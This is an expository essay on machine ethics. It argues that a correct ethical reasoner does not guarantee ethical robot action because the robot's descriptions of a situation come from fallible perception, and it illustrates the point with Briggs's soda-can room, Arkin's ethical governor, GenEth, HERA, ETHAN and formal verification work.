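# Why correct ethical reasoning does not by itself make a robot act ethically

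## The claim and the argument for it

Machine ethics is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to make machines behave in ethically acceptable ways. It deals mostly with machines that act among people, such as driverless cars, armed vehicles and care robots. In *Robot Be Good*, Anderson and Anderson, a computer scientist and a philosopher, point out that a robot which assists elderly people may face ethical dilemmas in ordinary situations. They also say they were the first to program a robot to act on an ethical principle.

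Much of the research concerns one component, the ethical reasoner. This is a program that takes a description of a situation and of the options in it, and returns which options are permissible, forbidden or best. A recent example comes from *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025), where the setting is a bridge over water. The reasoner works with two propositions, D for "there is a person in the water" and B for "there is a person on the bridge". It also has two default rules, which are rules that hold unless something stronger overrides them:

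- δ₁: from D, infer the obligation to carry out a rescue.
- δ₂: from B, infer the obligation not to push the person on the bridge into the water.

Sometimes the agent cannot meet both obligations, perhaps because the person on the bridge blocks the way to the person in the water. The rules' order of priority then determines which obligation the agent must meet.

D and B are morally relevant facts, meaning facts that change what the machine may or must do. An ethical question is a well-formed problem when it already contains every such fact, stated in the reasoner's own vocabulary. People can disagree about whether the rules and priorities are right, but once D and B are given, the answer follows mechanically. The argument below is about where D and B come from.

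### From the sensor to the motor

A robot is an embodied agent that senses its surroundings and acts in them through a body. Nobody gives it a D or a B. A rescue from the river takes four steps, and each can fail in its own way.

The robot first has to sense its surroundings. Its cameras, microphones and laser scanners turn light and sound into numbers, but glare on the water or a post in the line of sight may prevent them from detecting the swimmer at all.

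The software then has to produce a description. It combines the sensor readings with stored knowledge and whatever people have told the robot, and outputs a set of statements such as D. The components that do this form the interface between the world and the reasoner. The part that converts sensor data into logical statements, sometimes with a degree of certainty attached, is called evidential reasoning. A description can fail in many ways. The software may label the swimmer a buoy, the stored knowledge may be out of date, or a bystander may have lied. The software may also lack a category for the fact that matters, in which case the description is useless even though nothing in it is false.

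The third step is the verdict, which the ethical reasoner itself produces. Dennis and Fisher (2018), in *Practical Challenges in Explicit Ethical Machine Reasoning*, identify two kinds of mistake that are possible here. Programmers may code a stated set of rules wrongly, or the rules may fail to express what people value. Dennis and Fisher add that a robot must often do complex reasoning in real time, so a correct verdict can also come too late.

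The last step is movement. Even if the robot's reasoning permits reaching for the person in the water, its arm may knock the person on the bridge over the edge on the way.

### Briggs and the soda cans

Gordon Briggs's short symposium paper *Machine Ethics, the Frame Problem, and Theory of Mind* (2012) is about the second step. It starts from Alan Turing's list of things that sceptics in 1950 thought no machine would ever do. One of these is telling right from wrong, which Briggs thinks has consequences for society that the others lack, because robots were moving into war, medicine and care. In response, some researchers had encoded ethical rules in deontic logic, the logic of obligation and permission, and others had trained neural networks on moral cases. Briggs observes that all of these systems assume somebody has already supplied the high-level details of the situation, such as whether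 a soldier is surrendering.

He argues that the ability to answer well-formed moral problems is necessary but not sufficient for ethical behaviour. Even if a robot had a perfect ethical reasoner, a black box that never errs, he says it would still have to translate its low-level perceptions and its knowledge into the box's inputs, and mistakes in that translation could lead to unethical acts.

A perfect reasoner for the ethics of war or medicine does not exist, so it is hard to see directly what would happen if a robot had one. Briggs gets round this by shrinking the ethics. The earlier work that he discusses, by Ronald Arkin and Marcello Guarini, dealt with lethal force, where what is permissible depends on circumstances, the laws of war and the rules of engagement. Briggs considers replacing all this with a flat prohibition on harming humans, and then simplifies once more, to reduce what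 the robot has to perceive and work out. (He also remarks that realistic experiments on robots using lethal force against people would be "a bit tricky".)

What he ends up with is a room that holds a robot and a few towers of soda cans in different colours. The robot has stored knowledge of who owns the cans of each colour. A human operator gives it commands in ordinary language, and the robot can comply or refuse. There is a single ethical rule: it is unethical to knock down a soda-can tower that does not belong to the operator. In symbols, for an action a,

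forbidden(a) if and only if there is a tower t such that knocks_down(a, t) and not owns(operator, t).

This line is the only ethical reasoning in the set-up Briggs describes. A beginner could program it, and it never returns a wrong answer when given true values for the two predicates. So if the robot demolishes a tower that belongs to someone else, the ethical reasoner cannot be at fault, and the error in this set-up must lie in how the robot arrived at those values.

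Even here, the robot must identify the colour of the tower in front of it, look up who owns that colour, and work out what the commanded action would do to the tower. A yellow lamp may distort the colour, the tower may have changed owners since yesterday, and the robot's back may hit a tower as it turns on the spot. Most of Briggs's paper is about an operator who deliberately causes such errors by steering the robot with plain movement commands or by lying to it.

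The soda-can room is a thought experiment, so it can show that a certain kind of failure is possible and where that failure would have to occur, but not how often real robots fail in this way.

### The argument in steps

Briggs gives the reasoning in a paragraph. Set out as premises and a conclusion, it looks like this:

1. A correct ethical reasoner is correct only about the description it receives.
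2. A robot must produce that description itself.
3. Producing the description is a fallible process.
4. A wrong description can make a correct reasoner approve a forbidden act.
5. So a correct ethical reasoner is not sufficient for ethical behaviour.

The first premise is close to a definition. Let s be the actual situation, V(s) the right verdict in it, and d*(s) a true description of it that leaves out nothing relevant. A reasoner R is correct if R(d*(s)) = V(s) for every s. But the robot acts on R(d(s)), where d(s) is the description its interface produced. When d(s) differs from d*(s), the correctness of R does not determine whether the verdict is right. The verdict may still be right by luck, as when the robot confuses the blue tower with the green one but the operator owns both.

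The second premise distinguishes a robot from an adviser. A program that advises a doctor can leave the description to the doctor, who examines the patient and types in the answers, so any mistake at the interface is the doctor's. A robot that acts alone has no one to describe the situation for it. The premise can hold to different degrees, though. If every tower in the room had a radio tag with its owner's name, the robot would have much less to work out for itself. It would still depend on the tags staying on the right towers, and few places outside a laboratory or a warehouse have them.

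The third premise is empirical, and Briggs does not try to prove it. It requires only that errors sometimes happen, so it is hard to imagine anyone denying it outright. The fourth is just as modest, because one example establishes it. If the description lists the red tower as green, the rule above returns "not forbidden" for an act it is meant to forbid.

The conclusion therefore follows easily, perhaps so easily that it may not be very informative. "Sufficient" here means sufficient to guarantee, which is the word Briggs uses, and hardly any single part of a machine guarantees the performance of the whole. A perfect chess program will lose games if the camera over the board mistakes bishops for pawns. Movement is a further reason for the same conclusion, though Briggs does not discuss it, since a robot with a perfect reasoner and perfect inputs can still slip.

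The other half of the thesis, that a correct reasoner is necessary, is more open to challenge than Briggs's "certainly" suggests. A robot without wheels or arms needs no ethics to avoid knocking over somebody's tower. The philosopher James Moor calls machines whose good conduct comes from their construction implicit ethical agents. *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, in Philosophy Now, describes them as having automatic ethical reactions to given situations, whereas explicit ethical agents work out ethical judgements from information. Briggs's claim of necessity seems right for robots that have to handle cases their builders did not foresee, and doubtful for the rest. Moor describes the program inside an explicit agent as selecting the information relevant to an ethical decision and then processing it into a judgement. Briggs argues that selecting the information may be the harder part.

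### Two other gaps

A machine that reasons about ethics may fail to be ethical for two other reasons, which are easy to confuse with this one.

A reasoner may contain the wrong moral theory. If the rule in the soda-can room permitted knocking down any tower whose owner was absent, the robot could perceive everything correctly, identify every owner, and still do wrong. Dennis and Fisher class the lack of agreement about morality among the philosophical challenges of the field, and Briggs avoids the problem by stipulating that the reasoner is perfect. In practice, a simple way to separate the cases after an accident is to correct the inputs by hand and run the reasoner again. If it now forbids the act, the interface was at fault, and if it still permits the act, the fault is in the rules or the code.

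The computer scientist Drew McDermott distinguishes ethical reasoners from ethical decision-makers. In his view, reasoning about ethics differs from other reasoning mainly in being extremely difficult. It involves analogies between cases, imprecise precepts that may or may not apply, and conflicts among those precepts. Making ethical decisions also requires knowing what an ethical conflict is, by which McDermott means a clash between self-interest and what ethics prescribes. He describes a fanciful scenario in which a program appears to face such a clash, and argues that the clash would not be real.

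McDermott's gap and Briggs's are independent. A soda-can robot with flawless perception and motors would satisfy Briggs, who asks only that the robot's behaviour accord with ethical precepts. By McDermott's standard it would still not be making ethical decisions, since it has nothing at stake in leaving the red tower alone. An agent that truly felt tempted by self-interest, and resisted it, could meet McDermott's standard and yet might knock the tower down by mistake.

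### What remains in dispute

Since the argument is valid and its premises are logically weak, the interesting disagreements are about what it leaves open. One is the size of the gap between correct ethical reasoning and ethical action. Briggs speaks of "a serious chasm", but premises 1 to 4 would be equally true of a robot that misdescribed its surroundings once in ten years and one that did so every minute. Only evidence from real systems can distinguish the two cases.

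People also disagree about whether the gap can close. Briggs concludes that machine ethics faces the general, long-standing problems of AI, and that nothing in principle prevents us from solving them, though the solution may be far in the future. McDermott is more pessimistic. In *What Matters to a Machine?* (2011), he says that ethical behaviour is extremely hard to automate because it requires "solving all of AI", and even that might not be enough. Humans make mistakes about the facts too, so the sensible target is presumably a tolerable rate of error, which will depend on whether the robot stacks cans or carries a weapon.

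The remaining disagreement is whether any of this belongs to ethics. One could say that telling red from green is a problem for camera engineers, and that it does not become a moral problem just because a moral rule uses the answer. Dennis and Fisher's position partly supports this view. They separate the practical challenges from the philosophical ones and argue that the practical ones would remain difficult even if the philosophical ones were solved. They also propose building robots with the same division, using one program for ethical reasoning and several others to supply evidence, so that engineers could verify the reasoning separately from the accuracy of the evidence.

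One objection to this comes from the frame problem, the difficulty of working out which consequences of an action matter without examining all of them. *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009) argues that the lessons of this problem favour the view that exceptionless general principles cannot fully capture morality. If so, nobody can list in advance all the facts a reasoner will need, and picking out the relevant ones in a new situation itself takes moral competence. Dennis and Fisher concede part of this, since they regard the question of what makes a suitable ethical feature, the basic unit their reasoner would work with, as both practical and philosophical.

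Briggs's soda-can room shows clearly that a robot can have good ethics and bad inputs, but it can't settle whether getting the inputs right is purely an engineering problem. His rule specifies which facts count, ownership and demolition, so the robot only has to find out whether they obtain. In other settings, the inputs may involve more than engineering. A camera can detect whether a can is red, but whether a soldier with his hands half raised is surrendering depends partly on what surrender is and why it matters.

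## What ethical reasoners take as given

Briggs imagined a perfect ethical reasoner, and researchers have built many imperfect ones. In *Implementations in Machine Ethics*, Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues (2020) found 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines, some working programs and others designs detailed enough to program. All of these machines need a description of the situation, so it matters who or what supplied it during testing.

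### The ethical governor

According to Dennis and Fisher, the field generally credits Ronald Arkin's group at the Georgia Institute of Technology with the first implementation of ethical reasoning in a machine. In 2009 Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan demonstrated an ethical governor, a program meant to keep an armed robot's use of lethal force within the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The name comes from the device that James Watt used to keep a steam engine within set limits. The program sits between the software that proposes actions and the hardware that carries them out, and it either allows or suppresses each proposal that involves lethal force.

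The process starts with the perceptual system, which has to output a pair (p, λ) for each object of interest, where p is a class such as "combatant" or "noncombatant" and λ is the degree of certainty. Before the mission, people set a threshold τ for each relevant class. If τ for combatants were 0.95 and the software returned (combatant, 0.9), the target would not count as sufficiently discriminated, and the robot could not fire at it. The robot could try to raise the certainty, for instance by moving closer.

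An evidence generator then turns this output into logical statements. It also uses outside intelligence and mission data, such as the boundaries of the zone where the robot may attack. Typical statements are that the target is inside the zone or that it is close to a medical facility. The generator posts them on a "blackboard", a shared store that the rest of the governor reads, and recomputes them all each time the robot proposes an action.

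Next, the governor fetches its constraints. Some are prohibitions and others are obligations. Those that express the laws of war sit in a long-term memory, because they rarely change, and those for the current mission sit in a short-term one. If E is the set of statements on the blackboard, a proposed attack passes this stage if and only if

- no prohibition is true given E, and
- at least one obligation is true given E.

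The governor therefore suppresses an attack by default, even when nothing forbids it, unless a rule such as "enemy convoys must be engaged" requires it. If an attack passes this test, another component estimates the collateral damage and searches for the weapon and release point that would do the least harm. If the search finds nothing acceptable, the governor suppresses the attack and reports the reason to the robot's planning software.

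One of the prohibitions protects cultural property. In the governor's logic it reads:

TargetDiscriminated AND TargetWithinProxOfCulturalLandmark.

The governor's builders tested it in a simulation. A drone finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a cemetery, inside the zone where it may attack, and its controller proposes attacking them. The evidence generator posts that the target is discriminated, that it is inside the zone, that it is a group of soldiers and that it is near a cultural landmark. Both conditions of the prohibition are met, so the governor blocks the attack.

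Now suppose that the cemetery is missing from the drone's map and that its image software classifies the headstones as rubble. Nothing posts the statement about the landmark, so only the first half of the prohibition is true and the prohibition does not apply. The logic interpreter evaluated the rule correctly on the statements it had. The drone might still hold fire, because no obligation applies or because the damage estimate is too high. But the damage estimate uses the same perceptual and mission data, so it can't account for a cemetery that appears in neither.

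The governor blocks an attack when the target is uncertain, because it requires a discriminated target before it checks anything else. It can still permit an attack when the surroundings are uncertain, because the landmark figures only in a prohibition, which applies only if the blackboard contains a statement that the landmark is there. If the governor applies a threshold to hospitals and landmarks as it does to combatants, raising all the thresholds protects people whom the software might mistake for combatants but exposes hospitals that the software recognises with only moderate certainty. A designer could instead require positive evidence that no landmark is near. The robot would then err towards holding fire, though it might seldom be able to fire at all, since evidence that something is absent is often hard to get.

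In a second simulation, which requires more arithmetic, an enemy convoy stands between a hospital, a crowded apartment building and a taxi. The governor finds a release point for a 500-pound bomb that spares both buildings, although the bomb may kill the people in the taxi. To find this point, it needs the position of each building, the radius within which each weapon damages structures and kills people, and a score from 1 to 5 for the military necessity of the target. The score here is 2, for which a table of acceptable losses permits no more than low collateral damage. The builders supplied all these figures and described the weapon statistics and the table as hypothetical.

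The governor's builders were open about how much they assumed. Dennis and Fisher quote their statement that it is "a major assumption of this research" that a robot can achieve accurate target discrimination "despite the fog of war", and observe that the case studies provide the appropriate information as part of the scenario. The simulations did not address whether software can tell combatants from civilians. The builders had also not settled on a method for combining perception with outside intelligence, though they expected it to be probabilistic. Their demonstration is evidence that the governor holds fire at a funeral when its input includes the presence of a cemetery, but it offers no evidence about how often a real drone would have that information.

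Arkin later used the same architecture in the care of people with Parkinson's disease, who often lose control of their facial muscles, so that caregivers misread them and the relationship suffers. Jaeeun Shim and Arkin designed a governor that monitors patient and caregiver and intervenes with a remark or a gesture. Its evidential reasoner works from cues such as raised voices. These are much closer to what a sensor can measure than "combatant" is, but they still have to be interpreted, since a raised voice might mean anger or that the patient is hard of hearing.

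### Scores, causal models and annotated plans

Other ethical reasoners need quite different inputs. GenEth, a program by Anderson and Anderson, compares two options at a time. As Dennis and Fisher describe it, each option has a score on each ethical feature of the situation, such as harm, privacy or respect for a patient's autonomy. For options a and b and features 1 to n, the program calculates the differences

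dᵢ = scoreᵢ(a) − scoreᵢ(b).

The n differences mark a point in an n-dimensional space. The program has learned a principle from the judgements of professional ethicists, which divides this space into regions and assigns a preferred option to each. For example, the preferred option might be much worse for privacy than the alternative but slightly better for the patient's safety.

GenEth began as a standalone program. People wrote the scenarios by hand, and medical ethicists said what should happen in them. Later, the Andersons and a colleague connected it to a simulator of small humanoid Nao robots. There it chose among six actions, such as recharging, reminding a patient to take medication and notifying an overseer. The principle in that version had 13 regions.

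Suppose the robot has wrongly recorded that a patient took her tablets. Going off to recharge then gets too favorable a score for harm, the point lands in the wrong region, and the learned principle ranks recharging above reminding her. That ranking is correct for the scores it was computed from. The ethicists used their expertise to draw the regions, but that does not prevent a point from being misplaced.

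HERA asks for more than scores. Lindner, Bentzen and Nebel, in *The HERA Approach To Morally Competent Robots*, present it as a software library that can judge the same action by several ethical principles. Its input is a causal agency model, which lists the available actions, their possible consequences, equations stating what causes what, the agent's intentions, and a number for how good or bad each thing is. One of their examples concerns a care robot and an elderly man, Mr. Smith, who will not exercise. The robot considers telling him, falsely, that it will end up in the junkyard if it fails to motivate him. The equations are:

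- Mr. Smith has a false belief := the robot lies
- he is motivated := he has a false belief
- he exercises := he is motivated
- he is healthy := he exercises

The false belief has a value of −1, health +5 and ill health −5. Under the utilitarian principle, these values are added, giving 5 − 1 = 4 for lying and −5 for not lying, so lying is the only permissible option. The principle of double effect forbids using a bad effect as the means to a good one. It therefore forbids lying here, because the robot would be using the false belief to bring about health.

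The utilitarian verdict depends on the second equation. If the real Mr. Smith believes the threat but is so depressed by it that he stays in his chair, lying yields −1 − 5 = −6 and not lying still yields −5. A correct utilitarian reasoner with a true model would therefore forbid the lie, though it permits the lie with the false model. The principle of double effect forbids the lie in both cases, so how much damage a false model does depends partly on which principle the reasoner applies.

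People wrote the models in the published examples, and Lindner and colleagues name the need to engineer them as a limitation. They partly address this by letting the robot spread its belief over several models and update that belief from experience. In their illustration, taken from earlier work, a robot does not know whether cakes and deaths are good or bad. It starts with four models, one for each combination, and gives each a probability of 0.25. It then sees someone praise a cake and someone condemn a death. They assume that people praise good things with probability 0.8 and bad ones with probability 0.2, and condemn bad things with probability 0.8 and good ones with probability 0.2. The robot's belief that baking a cake is permissible by the utilitarian principle then rises from 0.5 to 0.8.

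But this robot learns only values. The four models assign different values to cakes and deaths but contain the same causal relations. Lindner and colleagues leave uncertainty about causes and intentions to future work. The learning also depends on the robot recognising that a sound somebody made was praise, and that the praise was about the cake.

*Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, by Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, describes the third of these systems, ETHAN, which controls an unmanned aircraft. Its top-level program is a "rational agent", which stores beliefs, goals and plans as separate data and selects plans according to its beliefs. Normally it uses plans that the designers assume to be ethical. If it runs out of plans, or if a plan is not working, it requests new ones from an outside planner, which returns each plan with a list of the ethical concerns it may violate. The agent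 carries out the plan whose gravest violation is the least serious. If plans tie, it chooses the one with the fewest violations.

One scenario is a brake failure on a runway. The concerns, from least to most serious, are damage to the aircraft itself (1), collision with airport hardware (2), collision with people (3) and collision with a manned aircraft (4). The planner offers three routes:

- Turn left, at the risk of damaging the aircraft (1) and the runway lights (2).
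- Turn right, at the risk of damaging the aircraft (1) and hitting a member of the airport staff who has strayed there (3).
- Go straight on, at the risk of hitting a manned aircraft that is crossing the runway (4).

The agent turns left, which is clearly the correct choice. But if the staff member has moved to the left since the planner located him, the lists are out of date and the agent still turns left.

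An error can also keep the ethical part of ETHAN from running at all. In the code for this scenario, the agent infers that all is well unless it believes that the brakes have failed completely. This is a closed-world assumption, which means that the program treats whatever it cannot establish as false. It has the same effect here as with the unmapped cemetery. If the brake sensor is dead, the agent never forms that belief, so it never requests new plans or consults its ethical policy.

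Dennis and colleagues say they produced the lists of violations with "hard-coded pseudo-planners" written for each scenario, since building a real planner was not the purpose of the work. They had developed the scenarios in discussions with a retired Royal Air Force navigator and a private pilot, so people rather than a planner established that a left turn endangers the lights and a right turn endangers a man.

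This is the usual arrangement. In their 2018 survey, Dennis and Fisher found that the case studies for the governors, GenEth and ETHAN either used very simple evidential reasoning or relied on an oracle, a source that supplies the information in the right form. They called the gathering of varied evidence a particularly under-explored aspect of the field. The finding is more credible because it is partly about their own system, but it covers only the main implementations they knew of, far fewer than the 48 machines that Tolmeijer and colleagues found. In *On Proactive, Transparent and Verifiable Ethical Reasoning for Robots*, Bremner, Dennis and colleagues say something similar about a further group of theoretical and simulation studies, which assumed the ethical implications of an action from known features of the environment.

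It still makes sense to test whether a reasoner works by giving it clean inputs, just as one would test a calculator by typing in the sums oneself. But good results in such tests are little evidence of what the reasoner will do when a robot has to supply the inputs.

### What a proof covers

Some builders have gone beyond testing and proved that their reasoners are correct. They usually use model checking, in which a program searches all the possible runs of a model of the system for one that breaks a stated property. Bremner and colleagues compare it to exhaustive testing. The checker runs the reasoner to the end on one set of inputs, then backs up, changes the inputs and tries again, until it has tried every combination.

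For ETHAN, the property is that the agent picks a plan that violates a principle only if every other available plan is worse, or at any rate no better. The checker establishes this for the lists of violations that come with the plans. Let A(p) be the violations listed for plan p, and T(p) the violations that would really occur if the aircraft carried it out. For the chosen plan p*, the proof shows that

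no available plan q has a better A(q) than A(p*).

What the people on the runway care about is that

no available plan q has a better T(q) than T(p*).

The guarantee is that if the annotations are true, meaning that A(p) = T(p) for every available plan p, the agent picks the least unethical of those plans. Model checking proves this conditional, but it cannot establish whether the annotations are true on a given runway.

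The "if" condition could be a little weaker, because some errors still leave the right plan ranked first. For example, the agent would still have turned left if the planner had left out the runway lights. The word "available" also limits the guarantee, because the agent compares only the plans it receives. The proof is still valid if the planner fails to find a fourth route that would have harmed nothing.

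Dennis, Fisher and colleagues (2016), in *Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems*, claim that their agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". This qualification is very close to Briggs's first premise, that a correct reasoner is correct only about the description it receives. As builders of such a system, they are the people best placed to dispute the premise, but they in effect include it in their theorem.

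In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) identify two broad kinds of property that one might prove about an ethical reasoner. Implementation properties concern whether the program applies its ethical theory correctly, which often means that it always chooses the option that is least unethical according to that theory. The property of ETHAN above is one of these. Scenario properties concern whether the programmers chose the right rules. Checking one involves describing a situation in which the right answer is already known and verifying that the system gives it.

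Their example of a scenario property is an unmanned aircraft that has to make an emergency landing. It may be able to use an empty field, an empty public road, a field with overhead power lines or a field full of people. The checker tried every combination of these options and confirmed, among other things, that the aircraft would land on the road only when no empty field was available. The ordering of the rules therefore gives sensible results. In every combination, though, the researchers stipulated which field had people in it. Implementation properties cover all possible inputs, true or false, and scenario properties cover inputs that are true by stipulation, so neither kind tests whether an input is true.

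Bremner and colleagues come closest to combining proof with physical experiment. They built what they describe as the first robot controller with formally verified ethical reasoning, and ran it on a Nao robot in an arena of 3 by 2.5 metres. A second Nao stood in for a human, and two objects stood at the far side, one of them designated dangerous. The ethical code was Asimov's three laws, which put human safety first, obedience second and the robot's own survival third. The researchers chose these laws because they are simple and well known, and did not recommend them. When the stand-in walked towards the dangerous object, the ethical robot went to intercept it, even if it had orders to go elsewhere. When the stand-in stayed put and ordered the robot to the dangerous object, the robot obeyed. Each reported result is a single run that the researchers considered representative of several.

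The controller had to interpret some of these robots' live sensor data. It inferred where the "human" was going by extending its direction of travel in a straight line and picking the nearest object. Its forecasts of walking times were somewhat inaccurate, but it replanned about once a second and the interceptions still worked. The researchers had also left a margin for such errors. Danger began one metre from the object, but in most runs the controller treated anything within a metre and a half as too close.

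The robot was given the morally relevant facts. Four cameras tracked reflective markers on the robots and objects 30 times a second, so the controller did not have to recognise anything in an image. The experimenters had decided which object was dangerous and which robot counted as human, and their script specified whether a destination counted as an order. The experiment shows that a verified reasoner can run on a moving robot with slightly noisy position data, but not that such a robot could recognise a hot stove or a child.

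With two candidate actions, the model had 1,192 states, and the checker took less than a minute to complete the proof for each of the three laws. With three candidate actions, it had not finished after a week. The researchers then added assumptions about the inputs. One was that comparisons are transitive, so if action 1 is safer for the human than action 2, and 2 is safer than 3, then 1 is safer than 3. The assumptions reduced the model to about 1.7 million states and the time to between 64 and 77 hours per law. Without them, the checker also quickly found cases in which the robot chose no action, because the comparisons it received were inconsistent and no action came out best. So even a proof about the reasoner alone may depend on an assumption about the interface, in this case that its outputs are at least consistent with each other.

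A proof by model checking also leaves a gap between the model and the running program. In *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour*, Dennis, Fisher and Winfield (2015) worked on verifying an earlier robot of this kind, whose ethical choices depended on a simulator. The verification used a 5-by-5 grid. Bremner and colleagues report that when researchers converted it into a probabilistic model, the results were very different from those of the experiments. One lesson they drew is that it is hard to extract an accurate model of an ethical module deeply embedded in ordinary robot code. They therefore wrote the new module in a restricted style that software could translate automatically for the checker.

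### Checking the parts separately

The builders of verified reasoners have a good reason for leaving perception out of their proofs. No single method can check a whole robot, so it makes sense to divide the robot into parts and check each by the method that suits it. A set of explicit rules has a manageable number of cases, which makes proof practical. Motor control has well-established engineering tests. An image classifier has nothing like a rule to prove things about, but one can measure its accuracy on a large set of pictures. Bremner and colleagues put their ethical layer outside the main controller partly for this reason, and the division that Dennis and Fisher proposed has the same purpose. Bremner and colleagues concede that they "cannot show that an agent always does the right thing" in an unpredictable world, and claim only to show that it acts for the right reasons.

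The reply seems right, though incomplete. A proof about the reasoner completely removes one source of error, which testing could never do, and it makes accidents easier to investigate because investigators can concentrate on the inputs. Engineers can also use it to work out what the other parts have to deliver. The proof for ETHAN, for example, turns the vague requirement that the aircraft be ethical into the more definite requirement that its planner annotate plans correctly. That requirement may be very hard to meet, but engineers can at least measure how far a planner falls short of it.

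It would also help if the robot could detect when the conditions of the proof no longer hold. Bremner and colleagues point to a method in which software uses a single specification of the assumptions to generate both the environment for the model checker and a monitor that runs on the robot. If the monitor detects a violation, the robot is in an unverified state and can react, perhaps by stopping. The monitor should catch inputs that contradict each other or break a stated assumption. It is less likely to catch a false input that is consistent with everything else, like the map without a cemetery, because it has no independent way to check inputs against the world.

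A harder problem for the division of labour is that some of the work belongs to no particular part. Dennis and Fisher describe a smart home that would not evacuate its occupants. The system was a re-implementation of HERA and used the principle of double effect. During a fire in the dark, the house should switch on the lights and raise the alarm. The model assigned "the lights are on" a value of −1, for the electricity, and "people are safe" a value of +10. People have to see to leave, so having the lights on was a means to their safety, but its negative value also made it a bad thing. The principle forbids using a bad thing as a means to a good one, so the house did not attempt an evacuation.

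It is hard to identify the faulty part. The reasoner applied the principle of double effect as its programmers had defined it. The system had no sensors, but they would have been right about the fire and the dark, and lighting does use electricity. The problem was how the model combined these facts. If it had attached the cost to a separate consequence, "electricity is used", that consequence would have been a side effect of the lighting, and the principle would have allowed the evacuation. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards this solution, though the system's developers could not at first agree on one.

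In Briggs's argument, a correct reasoner is supposed to receive a true description, and either model could serve as one. The models agree on every fact about the fire, the lights and the people, yet they lead to opposite verdicts. Checking a scenario property can reveal the problem, and the developers tried to verify that the house always evacuates in a fire, by day or by night. But someone has to think of the scenario first. Measuring the sensors' accuracy would not have revealed the problem, nor would proving that the program implements double effect correctly. Dennis and Fisher suspect that many people would have missed the flaw, even though the model fits on half a page and was written by people who build ethical reasoners professionally.

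## Turning sensor readings into morally relevant facts

One of Briggs's premises is that a robot must produce its own description of the situation. How difficult this is depends on which facts the description must contain. The colour of a tower is close to what a camera measures, but recognising that a soldier is surrendering requires much more interpretation.

A rough way to compare facts is to ask whether two situations could differ in the fact but give a robot exactly the same sensor readings. If they could, any program that computes the fact from those readings will give the same answer in both situations. It must therefore be wrong about one of them, however carefully its programmers trained it. A better camera helps only if it makes the readings differ between the two situations.

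### From colour to dignity

A red can under a yellow lamp may produce the same pixel values as an orange can under a white lamp, but the robot can photograph a white card, work out the lamp's colour and correct for it.

Sensors don't directly measure whether something is a person. No single pixel value or temperature identifies one, so engineers usually train a classifier on pictures that humans have labelled. A sharper camera would help the classifier tell a person from a shop mannequin. But if the training pictures included nobody in a wheelchair or under a blanket, the classifier may fail to recognise such people, however sharp the camera is.

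A robot cannot determine who owns an object by observing it. If Anna sells her red tower to Ben over the telephone, nothing in the room changes, so a camera pointed at the tower cannot detect the sale. Ownership depends on past events and on conventions about what counts as a sale or a gift, so the robot needs a record or a person to tell it who the owner is. Even with a correct record that Ben owns tower 7, the robot may mistake tower 7 for tower 9.

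Whether a soldier is surrendering depends partly on what he intends. He may raise his hands to give up, to signal to a friend or to set up a trick. To tell which, a robot needs information about the conventions of surrender, what has happened in the last few minutes and what people in that position usually want.

People constantly judge what others feel and intend. Van Grunsven (2021), in *Enactivism and the Paradox of Moral Perception*, describes passengers on a crowded subway train who, almost without thinking, hold the doors for a mother with a stroller and offer her a seat. When singers come round collecting money, most of the same passengers look at their shoes. Her paradox is that perceiving others as people with minds of their own is both very easy and very hard. Observers sometimes misread a particular emotion or intention, out of what she calls "pernicious ignorance". They can also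 fail to see a fully minded person at all, which she argues is a widespread problem in how some autistic people are perceived. A robot trained on human judgements would probably reproduce these errors.

Describing someone as "in danger" or their treatment as "undignified" involves a value judgement. To establish that a child near a pond is in danger, the robot has to predict what may happen and apply a standard for how likely and how bad a harm must be to count as danger. Dennis and Fisher point out that a simulator can help predict safety outcomes, but not establish risks to someone's free will. They think simulating the flow of information might be enough to find privacy risks on social media, but probably not in a family or among health workers. Dignity is even harder to assess, because two nurses may agree on every physical detail of how a robot lifted a patient and still disagree about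 whether it was undignified. Asking the patient seems a better way to find out than any measurement.

This order is only rough, since a person standing in a burning room is obviously in danger, and people can disagree about the colour of faded paint. A single system may also need facts from both ends of the range. In the simulated Nao robot that GenEth controlled, one ethical feature was "readiness", which depends mostly on battery charge, and another was "good".

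### What a symbol refers to

Suppose the interface outputs `surrendering(soldier3)`. For the reasoner, this is a string of characters that also appears in some of its rules. The symbol grounding problem, which the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad named in 1990, is the problem of how such a string comes to refer to anything in the world. Definitions alone can't solve it, just as someone who knows no Chinese can't learn the language from a dictionary written only in Chinese. At least some symbols need a connection to the world that doesn't depend on other symbols, for instance through a classifier that outputs "red" when something red is in view and not otherwise.

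Programmers can easily overlook a missing connection because they give symbols names they understand. Drew McDermott called such names "wishful mnemonics". In *Wishful Mnemonics and Autonomous Killing Machines* (2013), the computer scientist Noel Sharkey and the anthropologist Lucy Suchman cite his suggestion that programmers use a name like G0034 instead of UNDERSTAND and then see whether it is as easy to argue that the program understands anything.

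Sharkey and Suchman mainly criticise Arkin's proposal to give an armed robot a form of guilt. The robot's guilt is a single number, V_guilt, which rises whenever "perceived ethical violations occur". Once it reaches a threshold, the robot no longer fires. Sharkey and Suchman think "weapons disabler" would be a more neutral name. They also note that the robot relies on human input to register a violation. The word "guilt" is therefore misleading, because it suggests that the robot recognises its own wrongdoing.

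### Four kinds of wrong input

Even a well-grounded symbol can be wrong on a given occasion. The description that reaches the reasoner may contain four kinds of error:

- A wrong value. The Harpy is an Israeli weapon that circles over an area until it detects a radar signal. It looks the signal up in a database and attacks the radar unless the signal is friendly. If the database wrongly lists an ally's radar as hostile, the Harpy will attack an ally.
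- A missed fact. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, describe someone who wants to catch a bus on the other side of the street and plans to cross if no cars are coming. He doesn't notice an approaching car and starts to cross. His plan had a place for the car, and he would have stayed on the pavement if he had seen it.
- An outdated fact. Imagine a patient who agreed yesterday that a care robot may film her, and who told a nurse this morning that she has changed her mind. The robot's record was true when somebody made it.
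- A missing predicate. Sharkey and Suchman point out that the Harpy takes no account of where a radar stands, which might be on an anti-aircraft station or on the roof of a school or hospital. It has no way to represent the difference.

Engineers can reduce wrong values with better classifiers and cleaner databases, and missed facts by adding sensors or making the robot look again before it moves. They can reduce outdated facts by timestamping each record and having the robot check old ones. None of these measures adds a predicate that the robot lacks.

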